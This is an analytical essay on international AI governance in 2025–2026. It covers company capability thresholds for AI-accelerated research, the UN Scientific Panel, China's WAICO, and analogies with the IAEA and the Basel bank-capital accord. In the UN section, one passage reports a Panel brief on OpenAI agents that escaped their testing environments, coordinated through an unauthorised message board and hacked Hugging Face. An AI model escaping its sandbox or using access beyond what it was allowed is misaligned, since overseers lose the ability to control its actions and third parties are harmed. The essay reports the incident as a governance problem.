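The most durable institution to come out of the summits is a network of government bodies that test AI models. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate this work. That November, members including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

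The institutes in the network test the same models together, compare results and try to find out why the results differ, because governments could not apply a shared threshold if two institutes got different results for the same model. In joint exercises they have tested models in several languages and studied how to evaluate AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This work resembles the trial exchanges of seismic data that experts ran for years before governments negotiated the nuclear test ban. The network does not set thresholds, and its members have no mandate to do so. China is not a member, and the institutes' access to unreleased models depends largely on agreements with developers.

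The G7 instead asks companies to describe what they do. Under its Hiroshima AI Process, governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system based on the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on how they identify and classify risks, test and secure their models, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations submitted reports in the first round.

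A company can complete the OECD questionnaire without having a capability threshold, and a company that has one can just describe it. The OECD does not audit the answers. The main benefit is that companies answer the same questions, so readers can notice when a company avoids a subject. The process adds little for a company that already publishes a detailed framework.

### Three thresholds for one risk

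Yi Zeng, who directs a Beijing centre on the long-term effects of AI, responded to the companies' pledge in Seoul by arguing that thresholds "need to be interoperable", as quoted by the UK government. A reasonable test of this is whether a model that crosses one company's threshold would also cross the others'. The thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set for AI that accelerates AI research fail this test.

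| Company | Threshold for faster progress | Earlier period for comparison | Is an expected speed-up enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two years of progress in one year | 2018 to 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, for several months | 2024 | No |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress as a result of using AI | Unspecified historical rates | No |

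Anthropic wrote its 2024 definition in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It estimated that the effective compute behind the world's best model had been growing about 35-fold a year. At that rate, two years of progress in one year would mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

OpenAI's entry comes from the "critical" level in its April 2025 framework. A model also reaches that level if it can work as a research scientist better than humans can. The framework's lower level, "high", is for a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's wording comes from its September 2025 framework, which has a separate threshold for a model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

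If AI progressed three times as fast as in each company's comparison period, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. Google DeepMind probably would have too, although it could dispute what "substantially" means. OpenAI would still be well short of the fivefold speed-up, and would reach its critical level only if it decided that a model had become a superhuman research scientist. The critical level is OpenAI's highest threshold and the hardest to reach, but it also carries the most demanding duty, because OpenAI promises to halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

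METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled used a later baseline, March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already faster than in 2018 to 2024, doubling that rate would put Anthropic comfortably past its own threshold. But when Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied on expected progress, which would not have counted under OpenAI's test for speed or Google DeepMind's wording.

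Counting expected progress helps a company act in time, since by the time it has proof, the acceleration may already have happened. It also makes the threshold harder to check. An auditor can compare an observed speed-up with internal records, but an expectation depends on the company's own judgement, which could just as easily have led it to say nothing. Anthropic had an unusual reason to be careful, because it made the statement in a filing for investors ahead of a planned share sale, and companies can be liable for misleading statements in such filings. Securities regulators, who have no role in AI safety, may therefore have done more than the framework itself to make Anthropic careful.

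All three companies have revised their policies. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the acceleration threshold from another, for a model able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one developer would leave less careful ones to set the pace. That loosened the strongest promise the companies had made in Seoul. In 2025, OpenAI replaced a general category for autonomous models with one for self-improvement, and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It later extended its framework's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate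 research.

Each company's revision makes part of its commitment depend on what competitors do. This is understandable, but a threshold that every company may relax when another does is a weak limit, and no company can solve that problem alone.

### Industry bodies and standards committees

One solution would be for the companies to set a common threshold themselves, most obviously through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members fund and oversee the forum. Its staff compare the members' frameworks and publish technical guidance, and since 2025 the members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

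The Forum can use information that no government body has. But its members would have to agree to a threshold that could stop their own work, and they could withdraw the money they give the Forum. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators and courts may treat an agreement between competitors to delay products as a cartel, even when its purpose is safety. This gives companies a legitimate reason to want a government involved.

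Formal standards committees include more people. The main international committee on AI, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and the American body provides the secretariat. A standard normally passes its final ballot if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

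The experts who write the drafts usually depend on an employer to pay for their time and travel. A company with a large policy department can send people to every meeting, while a charity or university may struggle to send anyone. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members it could identify on the European committee writing standards for the AI Act worked for companies or consultancies. These members may know the subject best, and a majority of the experts does not give companies a majority of the national votes. But drafters decide which options are put to a vote, much as the government that writes the text did in the voting model.

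The committees have so far avoided deciding how much risk is acceptable. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, tells an organisation how to manage AI risks but lets it decide which ones to accept. A company could therefore comply fully while setting a very permissive capability threshold. Standards would be more helpful for specifying testing methods. A legislature could then set the threshold and refer to a standard for how to measure it. The two to four years it takes to develop a standard would matter less under this arrangement, though the tests might still be outdated by the time the committee finished.

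### The forum that companies now ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before a threshold requiring a slowdown could have any effect.

In September, AI company chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from fellow chief executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. According to the Greek news site reporter.gr, Trump rejected the idea, calling warnings about AI safety a hoax and arguing that a slowdown would give China the lead.

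In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for national legislation. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves. Both companies want common rules, but only the legislation Anthropic prefers could compel a reluctant developer to follow them.

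#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules written or enforced for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. Amodei replied then that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements.

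The reply about customers is weak, because Anthropic could profit from helping start-ups that build products on its models while obstructing those that train rival frontier models. The point about the exemption is better, because regulation tends to favour large companies when compliance costs about the same for everyone. A $10 million assessment would take 0.02% of annual revenue at a company earning $50 billion a year, but 10% at one earning $100 million.

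The proposed wait would have the opposite effect. Suppose the leading developer builds a new generation of models every 120 days and a slower competitor takes a year. If all work on the next generation stopped during a wait of 60 to 90 days, the leader's cycle would lengthen by 50% to 75% and the competitor's by only 16% to 25%. In practice, staff would continue working with older models, so the delay would be shorter for both. But the rule would still slow the fastest developer most, and according to METR that could well be Anthropic. Anthropic's recommendation of a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which it expects to affect itself more than most competitors, also counts against the charge.

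Sacks has a stronger case about the power to block training. A government that used it cautiously could preserve the leaders' advantage by stopping a newcomer from building a model as capable as their existing ones. Officials would also need technical advice, much of it from people who work at the leading companies or evaluate their models. Developers that release their models' parameters openly would face a particular problem, since they cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Congress could reduce these risks by applying the same published threshold to every developer and giving companies that are refused permission a quick appeal. Whether Amodei's plan would entrench the leaders depends heavily on such details.

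Companies have also mostly used their influence to weaken rules, as with New York's law and the proposed moratorium on state laws, which suggests a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. Under the Government.nl text, developers can keep their promise on outside evaluation by continuing what they already do. If Congress rejects Amodei's plan because companies might influence the rules, those companies will continue to write their own thresholds, except where another government stops them.

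## The United Nations and the organisations competing with it

Most governments have no frontier developer of their own to regulate, so an international forum is their best chance of influencing a capability threshold. But they have had few such chances. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the source of the UN estimate that Chesterman cited, an advisory body to the Secretary-General estimated that 118 of the 193 UN members were outside all seven leading AI initiatives.

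The advisory body left the UN's own initiatives out of those seven, which favoured the case for a bigger UN role. The figure is also out of date now that 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But it helps explain why many governments want to negotiate AI rules at the UN, where each has a vote.

### What the UN can decide

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, warned others not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its priorities. These include training and a real say for developing countries.

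The Panel's 40 experts write an annual report that brings together existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Under the 2025 resolution, the report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel can therefore describe what AI models can do and how sure researchers are, but it can't tell governments at what capability level a duty should begin. It also can't require a company to show it an unreleased model.

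The UN's Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss policy. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026 and the second is due in New York in 2027. An earlier draft of the resolution would have had governments negotiate a declaration, but according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the final version only has the co-chairs of the second Dialogue consult governments on "common understandings". Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. If governments agreed on a threshold in New York, it would only be an input to that review.

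The United States let the resolution through in 2025 but opposed the Assembly's appointment of the Panel's members in February 2026. The American delegation demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only Paraguay joined it. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to how the UN had chosen its members. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies.

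The American government has some reason to care who summarises the research, because a body that establishes the accepted facts can influence where governments later set a limit, though "overreach" seems a strong word for summarising research. In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on misaligned AI agents, which are agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from their testing environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments now have a common account of an actual loss of control, but the Panel has no investigators and depends on companies and victims to disclose such cases.

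| UN body | Who decides | What it can produce | Power over AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | An annual report and shorter briefs | None, but it can supply evidence |
| Global Dialogue | Co-chairs, after hearing governments and others | Summaries, and perhaps "common understandings" in 2027 | None, but participants can discuss them |
| General Assembly | 193 states, by vote | Recommendations, and treaties that states may join | Can propose a threshold but not impose it |
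| Security Council | 15 states; nine votes in favour and no veto | Decisions that bind every UN member | Could impose a threshold |

In 2004 the Security Council required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle, it could also require states to stop companies from training models above a certain level without outside testing. But Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto, so in the voting model the Council's ceiling is twice the lowest ideal among those five.

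### The Call for Control and the red lines

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were the two leaders behind the September Call. Besides calling for an institution to convene states, they asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to trusted evaluation. The request to companies is a little odd, because testing is mandatory only if someone other than the company can require it, and the leaders who signed could propose laws requiring it at home.

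The list published by Finland's president has 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Seven of the countries are in Africa, Asia or the Middle East: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Early reports disagreed about whether France had signed, but it is not on the list. The Call remains open to other leaders. Guterres supported it, and days before the General Assembly opened he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

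None of the 20 countries hosts a leading frontier developer, but they do have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, German firms make essential parts for those machines, and the Commission enforces the AI Act in a market that the developers want to keep. The signatories could use this leverage to put anyone who stays outside an agreement at a disadvantage, but they did not mention it in the Call.

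A year earlier, more than 200 scientists, former political leaders and other public figures had made a bolder request in the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust enforcement. Their examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026.

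The leaders who signed in 2026 dropped the deadline, the enforcement and the list of prohibited behaviour. This was partly necessary to get serving presidents and prime ministers to sign, because they, unlike scientists, would have to carry out what the document asked of governments. The two documents also call for different kinds of limit. A red line is a decision made in advance that the developer must stop. Under the 2026 Call, states would discuss what to do only once the system existed, when the developer would have more money at stake and its home government would have more reason to protect it.

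### The September debate in the Security Council

Two days after the Call, France used its turn as president of the Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation says it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems. Because the Council deals with threats to peace, France had to explain why AI belonged there, and it argued that AI gives more people access to expertise they could use in cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

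Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and a system that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Two months later, Altman's and Amodei's companies were publicly disagreeing about what to measure.

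The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He thought the Council and similar bodies should share good practices that help countries build their own expertise, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. The warning is fair, but it also supports the case for the Panel, which his government had voted against.

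Kratsios had rejected "centralized control" of AI in much the same terms a year before, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The American alternative is to sell AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* explains that the Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and, with it, American standards. Under that policy, American companies and lawmakers would choose the thresholds that matter abroad.

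China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, he supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI, wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice, and criticised exclusive groups that force countries to choose sides. The Russian news site CNews says China asked for restrictions on AI, but the measures in Xinhua's summary are more general, such as better regulation, emergency response and the alignment of national rules and technical standards. China may therefore support the UN's role without supporting a strict threshold.

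In each case, the forum that a government preferred was one where it had an advantage.

| Government | Where it wanted to handle AI rules in September 2026 | Its advantage there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At home, with its standards spreading through exports | It hosts most of the leading developers |
| China | The UN, and its own new organisation in Shanghai | Many developing countries support it |
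| Russia | At home, with dialogue between governments by consensus | Consensus gives it a veto |
| France | The UN | It has a permanent seat on the Security Council |
| Britain | The G20 | It holds the presidency in 2027 |

The source for Russia's position is Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting. Britain's foreign secretary described working towards a single set of global principles and standards in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The G20 has some merit as a forum because it includes the United States, China and the EU, along with India, Brazil and South Africa, and is small enough to negotiate in. But it works by consensus, so the American objection would be at least as great an obstacle there.

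### The Russian resolution

Two months after asking for consensus, Russia won a divided vote on a draft resolution on AI. It had submitted the draft in late November 2026 to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic issues. The draft's title referred to support for the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue, according to a TASS report carried by 72news. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it.

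The 79 votes in favour included those of Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to another Russian site, Nakanune. The 57 against included the United States, Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian reports give 42. The higher figure fits better with other votes at the same session, in which 183 or 184 states took part. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

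Russia's draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. According to CNews, Russia also wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and warned against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. The draft did not concern capability thresholds.

Some objections were about this content. The United States said the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western governments particularly resisted the passages on sharing technology.

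Other governments objected to how Russia was using the forum. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the subject there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Russia denied creating duplicate processes, and Chumakov accused the opponents of using tricks to postpone important decisions.

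A government that cares about thresholds has good reason to care about procedure, although governments can also use procedural objections to oppose a popular aim without admitting it. The Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue their mandates by consensus, and any later resolution presented as supporting them could change their priorities by majority vote. Mexico evidently saw this risk, since it asked others to respect the existing mandates, but it still voted for the draft, which shows that the procedural worry did not have to mean a vote against. The sponsor probably mattered too for many European governments, which have been reluctant to support Russian resolutions since the invasion of Ukraine.

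Two months after asking UN members to explore a new institution, Norway voted against a text affirming the UN's role in AI. It presumably still wanted the UN to be involved, but not on terms Russia had drafted. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the second Dialogue. Governments that cannot afford to attend the talks benefit less from having a vote in the Assembly.

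The Panel won 117 votes in February, when the issue was who should review the science. Russia's November text, which dealt with who should get the technology, won only 79. A resolution on thresholds would raise both issues, because a strict limit on frontier models could also restrict what developing countries can buy. Its sponsors might need to offer those countries access to AI to win the vote, and then risk losing the support of the governments that host the developers.

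### China's organisation in Shanghai

China supports the UN but has not relied on it alone. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By 12 August there were 38 founding members, according to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. No G7 or EU country has joined.

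Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on the BRICS countries, explains in Kommersant that WAICO is open to all states and covers only civilian AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. Any 26 of the 38 members could outvote the other 12, even if China were one of them. Sytnik doubts that equal votes will mean equal influence, because the headquarters is in Shanghai and the agreement provides no permanent, independent scientific body, no binding arbitration and no limit on how much one donor can give.

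WAICO's legal status is not entirely clear. The Russian site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but that date may apply only to the Russian government's decree approving it. Sytnik notes that many of the founders had not finished ratifying the agreement.

WAICO has no explicit mandate to set capability thresholds. Its aims include coordinating technical standards, training specialists and running joint projects. Its work on standards could cover how to measure capability, but it has no permanent scientific body, which would make this difficult. Any threshold it adopted would affect frontier development mainly through China, so the threshold's coverage would depend on whether China applied it to its own companies.

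#### Rival or partner of the UN

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organisation with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored how much each emphasises various principles, from 0 to 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative that led to it were the only ones open to every country that were also strongly oriented towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conclude that WAICO would give AI governance a second centre.

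Their index treats safety as the opposite of development, which is a drawback for anyone interested in thresholds. An organisation that cared equally about both would score the same as one that cared about neither. China's stated principles for AI governance include safety and controllability, so the score of +2 is little help in judging whether WAICO's members would accept a limit on dangerous models.

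In June 2026 the researchers gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional machinery. Within a month or two, the signed agreement had given it, on paper, a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a defined membership, which would raise the score to at least four.

WAICO's founders present it as a partner of the UN. They promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two weeks later, Fu Cong said that China would consult other countries on AI through the UN, according to China Daily (2026).

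WAICO competes more directly with Western-led forums, such as the OECD. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* warns that one bloc may not accept an audit or certificate from the other. A developer could then pass a capability test in Shanghai and still have to take a different one in Brussels, and governments would have trouble telling whether the two thresholds were equally strict.

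Sytnik argues that WAICO can offer something the UN lacks. The UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles, but it has no chips, cloud computing or models to share, while WAICO's members can run joint projects and match supply with demand. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a Business Times column, argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. This approach resembles the American export policy. A country that depends on another's AI may be reluctant to vote for a threshold that its supplier opposes, so WAICO could affect UN votes even while its members cooperate with the UN.

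For now, many governments are avoiding a choice between the competing groups. Brazil joined WAICO while working on an AI law similar to the EU's. South Africa, a founding member of WAICO, also signed the September Call. Kazakhstan signed the Call, joined WAICO and belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. According to Sytnik, the United States has drafted a warning that it could exclude countries from Pax Silica if they join the competing Chinese system. If it does, fewer governments will belong to more than one group and be able to broker a deal between them.

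### An agency or a network

The institution in the September Call would set standards, enable verification and bring states together, which is close to what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. OpenAI's leaders had proposed an AI version of the IAEA in May 2023. They suggested any project above a threshold of capability or computing power should be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Guterres said the following month he favoured the idea.

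The IAEA already plans its inspections around a numerical threshold called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country could make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms, and inspectors try to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within about a month. The figure is part of the agency's technical criteria, so changing it does not require states to renegotiate a treaty.

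The IAEA's 35-member board does not need consensus, so it can also reach conclusions that powerful members dislike. In June 2025 it declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. A similar board for AI could decide that a model had crossed a capability threshold even if the developer's home government disagreed. The IAEA also combines inspections with help in using nuclear technology peacefully. A similar exchange for AI might appeal to the governments that supported Russia's resolution mainly because they want access to the technology.

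Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear material usually begin by pointing out that plutonium is scarce and inspectors can weigh it, while anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them in minutes. Supporters reply that inspectors could track chips instead, though more efficient algorithms are making chip tracking less reliable.

The exemptions in the nuclear system are a bigger problem. Countries without nuclear weapons have to place all their nuclear material under inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers allow inspections only at facilities they choose. If the AI powers obtained a similar exemption, inspectors would lack full access to the countries where nearly all frontier development takes place. An AI agency would be of little use unless the United States and China accepted inspections themselves, and Kratsios has already ruled out much weaker arrangements.

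An international AI agency could also take too long to become effective. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, but it could not inspect all the nuclear material in a typical member state until the early 1970s. AI evaluators would have a head start, since government institutes already test models and outside evaluators work inside two developers, so the delay would probably come from negotiating the treaty.

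A technical body may not keep its threshold up to date. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a country could build a bomb with much less plutonium than the IAEA's threshold of 8 kilograms, and that the agency should lower it to about 1 kilogram. The agency kept the 8-kilogram threshold. A lower one would have required more frequent and more precise inspections. AI capabilities change much faster than nuclear physics, so every few months an AI agency would face the same pressure to keep an outdated threshold.

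#### The case for a network

Ryan Nabil opposes a single agency. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, he argues that AI raises such different problems in different fields that one organisation is unlikely to handle them all well. He would update existing UN institutions instead. For example, the aviation agency could deal with AI in aircraft and the World Health Organization with AI in medicine, while the Panel supplied the science. Governments could begin without waiting for a new treaty, and a failure in one field would not stop progress in the others.

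His objection is strong against an agency responsible for all of AI, but weaker against one that deals only with the most capable models, as the September Call describes. A model that escapes its developer's control falls outside the remit of aviation and health agencies, and no existing UN body has the expertise to investigate it or the power to obtain access. A network also leaves open who would announce that a model had crossed a threshold.

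The World Health Organization shows one way to assign that job. When a country identifies a health event that meets any two of four criteria, such as a serious impact or a significant risk of spreading abroad, it must notify the organisation within 24 hours. The director-general consults an expert committee and then decides whether to declare an international emergency, without a vote by member states. This can work quickly, but it depends on countries reporting honestly and still involves judgement. In January 2020 the committee was split over the new coronavirus, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later.

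*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a design between an agency and a network. An international organisation would check whether each country's regulator enforces common standards on its own developers, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The organisation would not need its own inspectors in every data centre, and the import ban would penalise countries that stayed out, which the September Call does not do. The design's weakness is that members would have to be willing to give up American or Chinese AI if either country refused to take part.

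The American position makes a full inspection agency unrealistic for now. The signatories of the Call could still set up a small secretariat with their own money, under a UN resolution or outside it. Its staff could draft definitions of capability thresholds, collect incident reports and ask for a meeting when published tests suggested that a model had crossed one. The secretariat could not make a developer stop. But work on the thresholds that governments promised in Seoul stalled partly because nobody was assigned to write them, and the signatories could give a secretariat that job without American or Chinese permission.

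## Deals between two powers and small groups

Two governments that control something other countries need can agree on a threshold and then get them to adopt it. The United States and Britain did this with bank capital in 1987. The United States now sets limits on AI chips in a similar way, and holds separate talks on AI with China.

### The 8% rule for banks

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A regulator that demands more capital makes its banks safer, but foreign banks with looser rules can then undercut them. After Mexico could not pay its foreign debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to set minimum capital levels and encourage other governments to strengthen theirs. American banks complained that Japanese rivals held much less capital and would take their business.

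The natural forum for setting bank capital rules was the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where regulators and central bankers from 12 rich countries worked by consensus. They had discussed capital for years without agreeing on a minimum, partly because they disagreed about what counted as capital. In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal that defined capital and weighted a bank's assets by risk but left the minimum to be set later.

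Large international banks had to be in New York and London, where the two countries' regulators could refuse to let a foreign bank open or expand if it fell short of their standard. By that autumn Japan had agreed terms with them. The Basel Committee published a draft in December 1987, and the members' central bank governors endorsed the final accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to meet this condition:

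capital ≥ 8% × Σ wᵢAᵢ

Aᵢ is the amount of asset type i that the bank holds, and wᵢ is that asset's risk weight. For example, the weight is 0% for rich countries' government debt, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank with $100 million in each of these would have weighted assets of $150 million and need $12 million of capital.

Japan accepted the 8% but won a concession on the definition of capital. Its banks owned shares bought decades earlier that were now worth far more, and the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gain as capital. A bank with shares bought for ¥100 billion and worth ¥500 billion could count up to ¥180 billion. When Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989, much of this capital disappeared. Negotiators of a capability threshold could strike a similar bargain, setting the same level for everybody but letting the most reluctant party measure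 it more generously.

More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord in some form, although it had no legal force and most had no part in writing it. Investors treated 8% as a sign of a sound bank, and a bank that met it could more easily get permission to operate abroad.

The committee's risk weights also affected countries outside it. A loan to a bank outside the OECD had a weight of 20% if it was due within a year and 100% if it was due later. Lending $100 million to a Thai bank for two years required $8 million of capital, while lending it for eleven months required only $1.6 million. This encouraged the short-term lending that foreign banks quickly withdrew in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, though it was far from the only cause. The committee admitted China, India, Brazil and other large developing economies only in 2009.

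#### The dispute over motive

Political scientists disagree about why the United States wanted the accord. Ethan Kapstein emphasised a shared interest in stability. Regulators feared that the failure of one large bank would spread to others, and none wanted to disadvantage its own banks by acting alone. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians wanted to shift costs to foreign competitors. Voters were angry about rescuing banks from bad loans, while the banks opposed stricter rules that applied only to them. An international rule satisfied both groups by imposing the heaviest adjustment on Japan.

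The threat to exclude foreign banks does not settle the question, because governments with a shared interest in stability would still need to stop free riders. Japan's resistance suggests that it expected to lose from the accord, which fits Oatley and Nabors's account better. But John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 30% while governments negotiated and adopted the accord. If he is right, the accord did not shift much of the cost to Japan, whatever the Americans intended. Governments can probably want both stability and an advantage, and a country asked to accept an AI threshold written by others will have trouble telling which they want more.

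### Computer limits, from Wassenaar to Washington

For a long time, governments set limits on computer exports in a consensus forum. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, agree on a list of weapons and sensitive civilian goods whose export each will control. The members include Russia but not China. Each government decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale, but changing the list requires every member's consent.

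The members often updated their computer threshold, raising it from 0.75 to 29 weighted teraflops (a measure of arithmetic speed) between 2006 and 2018. Ordinary commercial machines were getting faster, and a higher threshold meant less paperwork for every member's exporters. Tightening a control is harder in such a forum. In 2022, an American proposal to keep AI chips from China would have needed Russia's consent, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

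The United States set its own thresholds that October. Exporting a chip to China required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if the chip exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works with. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992.

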